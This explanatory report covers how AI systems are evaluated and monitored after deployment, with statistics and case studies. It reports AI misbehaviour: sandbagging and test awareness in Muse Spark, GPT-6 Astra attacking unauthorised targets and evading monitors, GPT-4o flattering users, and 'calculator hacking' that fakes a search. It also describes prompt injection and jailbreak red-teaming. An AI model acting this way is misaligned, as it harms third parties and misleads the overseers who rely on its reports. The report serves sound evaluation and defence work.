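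In an analysis of its own model, Muse Spark, Meta found evidence of an effect on behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch, and most were external evaluations whose materials were public. Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

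Awareness of being tested could also lower a model's scores, since the model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging. According to Kili Technology, when testers instructed Muse Spark to sandbag, its scores on the targeted abilities fell by 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge score changed by only 0.4. Meta did not find sufficient evidence that the model sandbags without instruction.

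Some testers withhold a verdict when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

### What testers run and what customers get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models with their safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, on agents that acted against real people and organisations during one of its own tests, explains that the institute uses deliberately permissive conditions to find out what models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. This makes sense, because a criminal who gets past the safeguards can use the model's full abilities. But the results then describe a system without safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot buy.

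In September 2026, AISI published the results of simulations it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that block harmful cyber activity turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets it had not been authorised to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope.

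This is good evidence that, in these simulations and without filters, Astra goes beyond its instructions more often than the two earlier models. The 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence about how Astra behaves in use. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. This could raise the figure if the model attacks more freely because it believes nothing real is at stake, or lower it if the model holds back because it suspects that someone is watching. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

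Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. In a real company, an employee might have said no, or the company might have set up the same automated reply.

OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage. The rate for the finished product is probably lower than 29.2%, but nobody can calculate it from the rate for the bare model.

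Meta reports that attackers seeking help with cybercrime had a success rate of 9.0% against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against the complete Meta AI product. The rest of the product added little protection in that test, which shows why guessing its effect is risky.

AISI's Zero Energy test, published in December 2026, measures ability rather than willingness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes it as a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. A model had to gain control of the company's research systems. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

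Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The arithmetic behind the 3/*n* rule also works for successes. If every run has the same chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs put that chance above 78% with 95% confidence. This applies only to repeated attempts on the one network AISI tested, which is a sample of one from all the networks that companies run.

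Evaluation awareness matters less for a result like this, because a model that recognises a test can hide an ability but can't fake one. It can still take a shortcut, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details.

Other conditions also made the test easier than a real break-in. The models' safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching and responding. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran with one Windows security feature disabled. However, Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' results.

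Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as warning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

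OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Zero Energy is therefore much less useful to a company deciding whether to buy Astra, but a company deciding how well to defend its network should still take it seriously, because attackers may get past those safeguards or use another model.

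### Replaying real conversations

Both gaps narrow if testers use real requests and a set-up close to the real product. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to do this. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off just after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other programs count instances of the known kinds. The researchers use these counts to forecast how often each known kind will occur after release, then run the same programs on real traffic to check the forecast.

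The retailer could do the same before an update. It would take last month's refund conversations, replace the old assistant's replies with the new version's, and have staff check them.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI picks from real traffic because they made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts were right in seven of the 13, which is about what guessing would achieve.

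The replays also predicted the actual rates fairly well. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, and the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly with the actual rates.

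A better baseline is the forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. They did better in the categories where the rate of misbehavior had changed. There were 11 of these, and the replays were more accurate in eight. Developers most need a warning about such changes, but they can't know in advance which categories will change.

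The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame differences between their test set-up and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live set-up, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a test made of real conversations can therefore mislead if its surrounding software differs from the live product's.

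Replays seem to solve most of the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. A second copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Alignment tests also came up less often in the model's own reasoning during replays than in real use.

Tools are harder to replay, because an untested assistant with access to the retailer's live payment system may pay thousands of real refunds during the test. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the relevant code, records of past responses and read-only connections to some services. In a test on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. When the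 simulating model lacked the extra information, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

### Where replays fall short

Privacy restrictions exclude much of the data. OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The retailer's assistant uses an API, so OpenAI's forecasts would not cover its customers. The data would also lack the photographed receipts that cause the assistant trouble. The retailer has its own conversations, but it needs the right to reuse them and has to check that the supplier has not trained on them.

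Outside testers have even less data to work with. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. OpenAI cautions that people who agreed to share their chats probably used ChatGPT for less sensitive things than most users do.

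Replaying a sample of conversations can also miss rare events. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers can replay more of the risky conversations and then correct the total for this, but they need to know which conversations are risky.

This may help to explain why two findings about Astra seem to conflict. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff, OpenAI found that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary programming tasks rarely give a model the opportunity to attack anyone, and completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness.

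Finally, replays require past traffic. Old conversations contain the requests people made of the old model and the tricks that worked on it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. If the retailer lets its assistant issue vouchers for the first time, it will have no voucher conversations to replay. It will have to write the test cases itself, or let the assistant issue vouchers to a few real customers and watch what happens.

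## How can an operator tell that a deployed system has stopped working well?

If the retailer lets its assistant issue vouchers to a few real customers, someone has to decide what to record and how big a change should cause concern. Monitoring can easily produce more figures than anyone has time to read, and many of them may look normal while the system is failing.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The table applies each category to the refund assistant and lists a difficulty reported by workshop participants or in published papers.

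| Category | Question | Example for the refund assistant | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Staff re-check a random sample of refund decisions | Reliable right answers to compare with are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed calls to the payment tool | Logs are scattered across many machines |
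| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | How often customers rephrase a request or ask for a person | Pop-up surveys attract mainly unhappy people |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Bursts of claims in nearly identical wording | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Share of refusals that break consumer law | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
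| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of customers get more refusals | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

The categories overlap. A slow payment tool that causes double refunds is both an operational fault and a functional one.

Many of the participants' complaints applied to all six categories. Participants lacked trusted standards, and some said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do about an anomaly. Companies along the supply chain also share little information, so the retailer may not know what its supplier has changed, and the supplier may never learn that the assistant has paid a forbidden refund. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to find. The retailer can collect response times more easily than it can check whether decisions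 were correct, so its monitoring will probably focus on speed.

More data does not help if people disagree about what the system should achieve. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software used in US criminal justice to predict who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk of reoffending in every group. An operator should therefore choose a measure and an acceptable level before seeing the results.

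### Drift in requests and drift in right answers

A system can get worse because the inputs change or because the right answers do. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. In covariate shift, the distribution $p(x)$ of requests $x$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between requests and their right answers $y$, stays the same. In concept drift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same.

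The photographed receipts are an example of covariate shift. Concept drift would occur if the retailer extended its returns period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updated the assistant's instructions. Customers would send the same requests as before, but many of the assistant's refusals would now be wrong. Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes. After a faulty batch of kettles, for example, a larger share of refund claims will be justified, though the justified claims will look much the same as before.

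The retailer can detect covariate shift without knowing any right answers. Software can compare this month's requests with last month's every day by length, language and type of attachment. A shift towards photographs, for example, may be harmless, because the assistant might read them well. Pure concept drift doesn't change the requests, so the retailer can find it only by checking decisions.

Operators often learn only later whether a system's decision was right. The retailer may discover a fraudulent refund only when it counts its stock or a bank disputes a payment. It may never learn of a wrongful refusal if the customer gives up and shops elsewhere. In a hospital, if an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and she never becomes seriously ill, her record may make the alarm look false, even if the treatment prevented the illness.

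Language models are also harder to assess because many different replies can be acceptable, and two members of staff may disagree about a goodwill refund. Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude language models and cover only predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk. Their methods are fairly well suited to checking the assistant's decisions to pay or refuse a refund, but not the tone or accuracy of its replies.

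### How many cases it takes

Suppose the assistant has been getting 5% of refund decisions wrong, and the retailer wants to know if the rate has risen to 8%. Staff take a random sample of decisions and work out the right answer to each. The usual approximation for the number they need is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.05 and $p_1$ is 0.08. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The required sample is about 380 cases. Staff should expect around 19 errors among them if the error rate is still 5% and around 30 if it has risen to 8%, and they would raise the alarm at 27.

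That calculation assumes the old 5% rate is known exactly. If the retailer has to estimate the old rate from a sample too, it needs about 830 cases from each period. Rare failures require much larger samples. Staff would have to check about 8,000 cases to detect a rise from one error in a thousand to two.

Repeating the test creates a different problem. If the retailer tests a new sample every week at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

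$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

A stable assistant would set off two or three alarms a year on average, and staff might start to ignore them. The retailer could make each weekly test strict enough that the chance of a false alarm over the year is only 5%. But staff would then have to check about 910 cases instead of 380 to keep the same chance of detecting a real rise in any one week.

### Testing as evidence comes in

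A sequential test lets the retailer check the results as often as it likes. Dolin and colleagues recommend these repeated checks as one way to use fewer labels (the right answers that people attach to cases), and they mention e-values as a way to control false alarms.

An e-value works like a gambler's pot. The retailer starts with a score of 1. Each time staff find a wrong decision, they multiply the score by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6. Each time they find a right one, they multiply it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968. If the true error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

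$$0.05 \times \frac{0.08}{0.05} + 0.95 \times \frac{0.92}{0.95} = 1$$

A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Likewise, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the error rate stays at 5%, even if staff check it after every case for years. If the error rate is 8% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 cases on average. The retailer therefore needs about as many labels as for a single ordinary test, without the 93% chance of a false alarm.

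This score falls during healthy periods, so it can be slow to detect a later decline. After 1,000 cases at a 5% error rate, it is typically about 0.001. If the assistant then gets worse, staff may need to check more than 1,200 further cases before the score reaches 20. A CUSUM chart fixes this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the operator sets the threshold based on how often it can tolerate one. Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work that used such charts to track changes in the inputs of medical AI.

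The false alarm problem returns when an operator monitors many charts. If the retailer ran 20 independent weekly tests for different languages and products, each at the 5% level, it would get about one false alarm a week. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

Like the 3/*n* rule, the simple versions of these tests need independent cases, and 50 disputes caused by the same bankrupt courier are not independent.

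### Getting by with fewer right answers

Staff can also use active labelling, in which they check the cases likely to be most informative, such as those on which several models disagree. These cases are harder than average, so the retailer can't compare their error rate directly with the usual 5%. Dolin and colleagues cite selection methods that keep the statistical test valid and make it more likely to detect a change.

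Another option is a surrogate label, a quicker measure that stands in for the right answer. Hospital researchers have used readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. The retailer could count customers who contact it again within two days of a decision. But surrogates can drift too. If the retailer makes its contact page harder to find, repeat contacts will fall even though the assistant is no better.

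A second language model can also grade the assistant's decisions. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) call such graders autoraters and prefer one from a different model family. Suppose an autorater flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the share of flagged decisions rises from 9.25% to 11.8%. Detecting that takes about 860 cases instead of 380, which is worthwhile if automatic grading is cheap. The bigger danger is that an update to the autorater could change the share of flagged decisions while the assistant stays the same, so staff need to keep marking some cases themselves.

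An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. If 2% of requests are in Polish and the error rate on those rises from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%. Detecting that increase would take about 3,800 randomly chosen cases, but ten Polish ones would probably be enough if staff knew to check them. Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the subgroup on which performance has fallen most, but describe this as an open problem. The more groups an operator searches, the more likely it is to find one that looks bad by chance.

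Dolin and colleagues would first test whether the data has changed, and test the model's performance only if it has. This suits a hospital whose model stays fixed, but it suits the retailer poorly, because an update by the supplier can make the assistant worse even when the requests and their correct answers stay the same. The retailer should test performance directly, whether or not the requests have changed. Dolin and colleagues also answer critics who would rather let a model keep learning from new data than test it for drift. They say that such learning usually needs frequent correct answers too, and that a constantly changing model is harder to audit.

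### The Epic sepsis model

Three well-documented failures show which signals have worked in practice. The first involves a model from Epic, a medical records software company, that warns hospital staff which patients are at risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can prevent death.

Researchers outside the company compared the first version's predictions with what happened to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 for these comparisons. In the best-known one, from 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that the model had missed about two thirds of the sepsis patients at their hospital. The patients were admitted in late 2018 and 2019, so the public learned of these failures more than a year and a half after they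 happened.

Bedside monitoring was unlikely to reveal the problem because doctors could see false alarms but got no signal when the model missed a patient. Hospitals could have checked the model against their own records, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally.

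A deployed system can perform badly without any drift. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a test of whether performance has fallen from a test of whether it meets a minimum standard. A model that has performed badly at a hospital since its first day can pass the first test every week, but it will fail the second if the standard is high enough.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version trains on local data, whereas the first used fixed coefficients. In the multicentre validation, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems, AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance was much better but varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false.

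A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when an illness is uncommon. If 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 16 of them along with 10% of everyone else, it will raise 98 false alarms, and only about one alert in seven will be right. A hospital therefore has to check how many alerts its staff can handle, as well as how well the model ranks patients.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

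In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the problem from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

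By this account, OpenAI recognised the fault within three days of starting the rollout. That is quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the offline and A/B results were positive. OpenAI later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

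The A/B test was weak because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that adding them probably made the model more agreeable. A user who enjoys flattery may give it a thumbs up, so the test could favour the behaviour that OpenAI needed to detect. The retailer would have the same problem if it judged its assistant by customer satisfaction, because customers who get refunds they are not entitled to will be pleased.

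### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began accidentally sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The other came from a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and could exclude the most probable token when a model selected the next one.

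Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made that fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed its main fixes between 2 and 12 September, though the routing fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

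Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and released changes to small groups of users first. Its tests did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The errors may also have been too rare to distinguish from chance variation. If 0.8% of the questions in a 1,000-question test go to the wrong servers, and the model gets all of those wrong, its score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, which is about 1.3 points for a model that normally scores 80%.

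Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Other users saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

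A program could easily have detected the stray characters, because counting replies that switch alphabets doesn't require knowing the right answers. Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process. It also promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers.

Users' complaints again pointed to real faults in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three product changes that affected different groups of users at different times. One change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it at every turn afterwards, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that all three problems were fixed by 20 April and had not affected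 the company's API. A test of the model through the API would therefore have missed them.

In both of Anthropic's cases and in OpenAI's, user feedback helped reveal a fault that the company's tests had missed. But the companies chose to publish these three cases, and faults that internal tests detect before release rarely lead to a public report. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often such tests work.

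### Checking whether the supplier has changed the model

The retailer cannot inspect its supplier's servers, but it can check whether the service still gives the same kinds of answers. It sends a few short prompts many times each and stores the replies. It repeats this at intervals, with the same prompts and settings, and compares the new replies with the old ones.

For example, a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 might answer 7 in 60% of its replies. If an update lowers that to 45%, the retailer has an 80% chance of detecting the change by comparing about 140 replies from before the update with 140 from after it, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Each reply is only about one token long, and nobody has to mark it. If the retailer repeats the comparison every week, it again needs the same protection against false alarms.

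For longer replies, the retailer can measure how similar replies are within each batch and between the two batches. If replies are less similar between batches than within them, the model or its settings have probably changed. Dolin and colleagues list one such method, maximum mean discrepancy, among tests for complex data.

Researchers at Stanford University used this method in 2024 to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Replies from 11 of them differed detectably from those produced by Meta's published weights. An outsider testing a closed model usually has only the service's earlier replies for comparison, so the test will miss any change made before those replies were collected.

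A difference is a good reason to run a held-out test again, but it does not prove that the supplier has swapped the model or that the service is worse. The supplier may have changed hidden instructions or moved to another type of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and it warned that its fix for the token fault could slightly change which tokens the model considers.

A clean result also does not rule out a fault or a substituted model. Of 140 test requests sent in early August 2025, only about one would have gone to the wrong servers at Anthropic. A dishonest supplier could recognise the repeated prompts and send them to the original model. The retailer can make this harder by mixing test prompts with ordinary traffic and changing them regularly. The signed fingerprints from secure enclaves would be stronger evidence, but only if the supplier ran its public service inside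 an enclave and let customers check it.

### Pooling users' reports

A customer who gets one bad reply cannot know whether it was a fluke. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people report specific experiences with an AI system to an administrator, who combines the reports to look for patterns. Certain patterns would lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version of the AI system. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside organisation.

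They take the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects as a model. Its staff look for side effects that people report more often than expected for a particular vaccine. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later analysed the pooled reports and found that the higher risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

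By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the relevant company, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing them together. The comparison supports their case for pooling, though the two agencies also differ in their powers and subject matter.

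The retailer could apply the same idea to complaints about its assistant. Suppose it receives 60 in a month, 12 of them from customers who attached photographs. If those customers account for 5% of conversations and are no more likely than others to complain, the retailer should expect about three complaints from them. The chance of 12 or more would be less than one in ten thousand.

But people who photograph a receipt may also be more likely to complain. If they were four times as likely, that would explain the whole excess. Dai and colleagues describe a method that handles this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates can vary between groups. If the retailer assumes that people who send photographs are at most twice as likely to report a failure, the failure rate for that group must still be about double the average. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which the retailer could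 check by reviewing a random sample of conversations from both groups.

Social media already pools complaints informally. Dai and colleagues argue that posts about GPT-4o's flattery spread widely because the problem affected many users and produced funny or alarming examples. They date the update to the third week of April and its withdrawal to about a week later, while OpenAI's account gives a shorter delay. Reddit reports of people developing spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT had not led to a comparable public response. Dai and colleagues speculate that this was partly because Reddit is worse at combining individual stories, though they admit that problem was also harder to fix.

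Outside groups can collect reports without a company's help. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to gather reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. It found that non-English speakers were the most seriously affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm, so an outside group may find a problem without being able to fix it.

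Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI that meets their full definition and is in mainstream use, so the evidence for their proposal comes mostly from other fields and narrower projects. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, argue that complaints alone are unlikely to be enough for AI in health. This seems right, because a patient who receives wrong but plausible advice has no reason to complain. Reports work best for problems that users can recognise, and random checks are still needed for the rest.

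### Privacy and cost

Monitoring can require staff to read conversations that contain addresses, bank details and sometimes medical information. Removing names may not make these conversations anonymous, because times and other details can still identify someone. Rao and colleagues also cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, and business customers' contracts may forbid sharing them.

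Anthropic's privacy rules made its 2025 faults harder to diagnose because they limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The same rules protected every user, including the great majority whose conversations would not have helped the engineers.

The retailer can reduce the conflict by starting with the least sensitive information, such as counts of refunds, failed payments and repeat contacts, which don't require anyone to read a conversation. If those counts change, staff can read a small random sample of conversations with the personal details removed, along with any that customers have chosen to report. A company can also use software to group conversations by subject and show staff only summaries. Anthropic has built such a tool, Clio, but Rao and colleagues note that it cannot establish for certain what users intended.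 Summaries may also omit the detail that explains a fault.

Workshop participants also complained about the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified people. Some said customers would not pay for monitoring as an extra feature. If checking a refund decision takes five minutes, the 380 cases in the earlier example take about 32 hours, and the 8,000 needed for a rarer failure take about 670. Long, multi-step tasks are likely to take much longer to check.

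However, the size of the random sample needed hardly depends on how much traffic the system handles. A company with a million requests a day could use those 32 hours to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, which would mean 30,000 extra mistakes a day. That time is easy to justify if the company can act on the result. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there is usually no time to retrain a model once it is in use, so the company should keep an earlier version ready to restore.

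A small shop with 500 requests a week would have to check three quarters of them to detect the same rise, which would cause only 15 extra mistakes a week. Unless the law requires more, the shop would probably do better to cap the refunds its assistant can approve, read every complaint and re-check a few dozen decisions each month. The complaints and re-checks would reveal a sudden collapse, but the shop would have to rely on its supplier to notice a gradual decline.

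## What can red teaming show about a system already in use?

A thief who claims a refund on goods he never bought tries to look like any other customer, so random checks of the retailer's logs will often miss him. In a red-teaming exercise, the retailer has people or a program attempt the same fraud and records which attempts succeed.

Red teaming mainly produces a list of flaws, with proof that each one is real. Many exercises also produce an attack success rate, which is usually harder to trust than the list. This rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the system does something it should not.

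### From the threat to the retest

The retailer first decides which attacker to imitate. The attacker might be an angry customer with a phone, a gang with hundreds of accounts, or someone who never talks to the assistant but hides instructions in a document it will read. The last attack is called an indirect prompt injection. In a direct one, the attacker types the instructions into the chat.

A red team needs at least as much access as the attacker it is simulating would have. More access, such as a copy of the assistant's instructions, saves time and gives the team information that a patient attacker could learn over months. But an outsider may struggle to find a flaw the team found with inside knowledge, so the team should record what access it used. If the tests are meant to support a claim about the deployed system, the team must leave the filters and account limits on.

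The retailer should also write down what counts as a failure before anyone starts. Anyone can check a log for "the payment tool receives an order to refund a purchase that the policy excludes", but people would argue about whether "the assistant behaves inappropriately". *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the rules that Scale AI uses for computer security. Graders first score the user's request without reading the model's answer, because they would otherwise judge the user's intent by how dangerous the answer was. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. For example, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

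Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The retailer needs the same rule, because an assistant that refused every refund would stop all fraudulent claims but also turn away customers who are owed their money.

During the search, the team makes an attempt, studies the response and adjusts. It should log failed attempts as well as successful ones, because nobody can calculate a success rate without both.

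People or another language model then grade the results. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. As with the sepsis alerts, false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If the assistant fails in 1% of attempts, and the grader flags 90% of the failures and 2% of the harmless replies, the measured failure rate will be about 2.9%, and roughly two thirds of the flagged replies will be harmless. Staff therefore need to read the flagged replies and a sample of the others.

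The quickest fix is to block the wording that worked, but an attacker can easily find another wording. It is safer to have the payment tool itself check that the customer bought the goods, because the refund then fails whatever the attacker gets the assistant to do.

A retest has to repeat the old attack many times, because many attacks work only occasionally. If an attack worked in 5% of attempts, there would be a 36% chance of it failing 20 times in a row even if the fix did nothing. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The team should also look for new attacks with full knowledge of the fix, and check that honest customers still get their money.

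### Experts

Experts can find subtle flaws, but they are scarce and expensive. AISI therefore measures how well a system is protected by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests that its developer has trained it to refuse.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI credits progress in this area to several companies' extra layers of safeguards and their efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

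The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is a lot to conclude from two systems. Suppose that finding a jailbreak is a matter of luck, with the same chance of success in every minute of searching, and that AISI observed one search per system. Let $R$ be the observed ratio of the two search times divided by the true ratio of their averages. Then

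$$\Pr(R \le r) = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

and $R$ will lie between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases. An observed ratio of 42 is therefore consistent with a true ratio of anywhere from about 1.1 to about 1,600. Skilled searching is probably less erratic than this, so the real uncertainty should be smaller. It is reasonable to believe that the second system was harder to break, but the number 40 deserves little weight.

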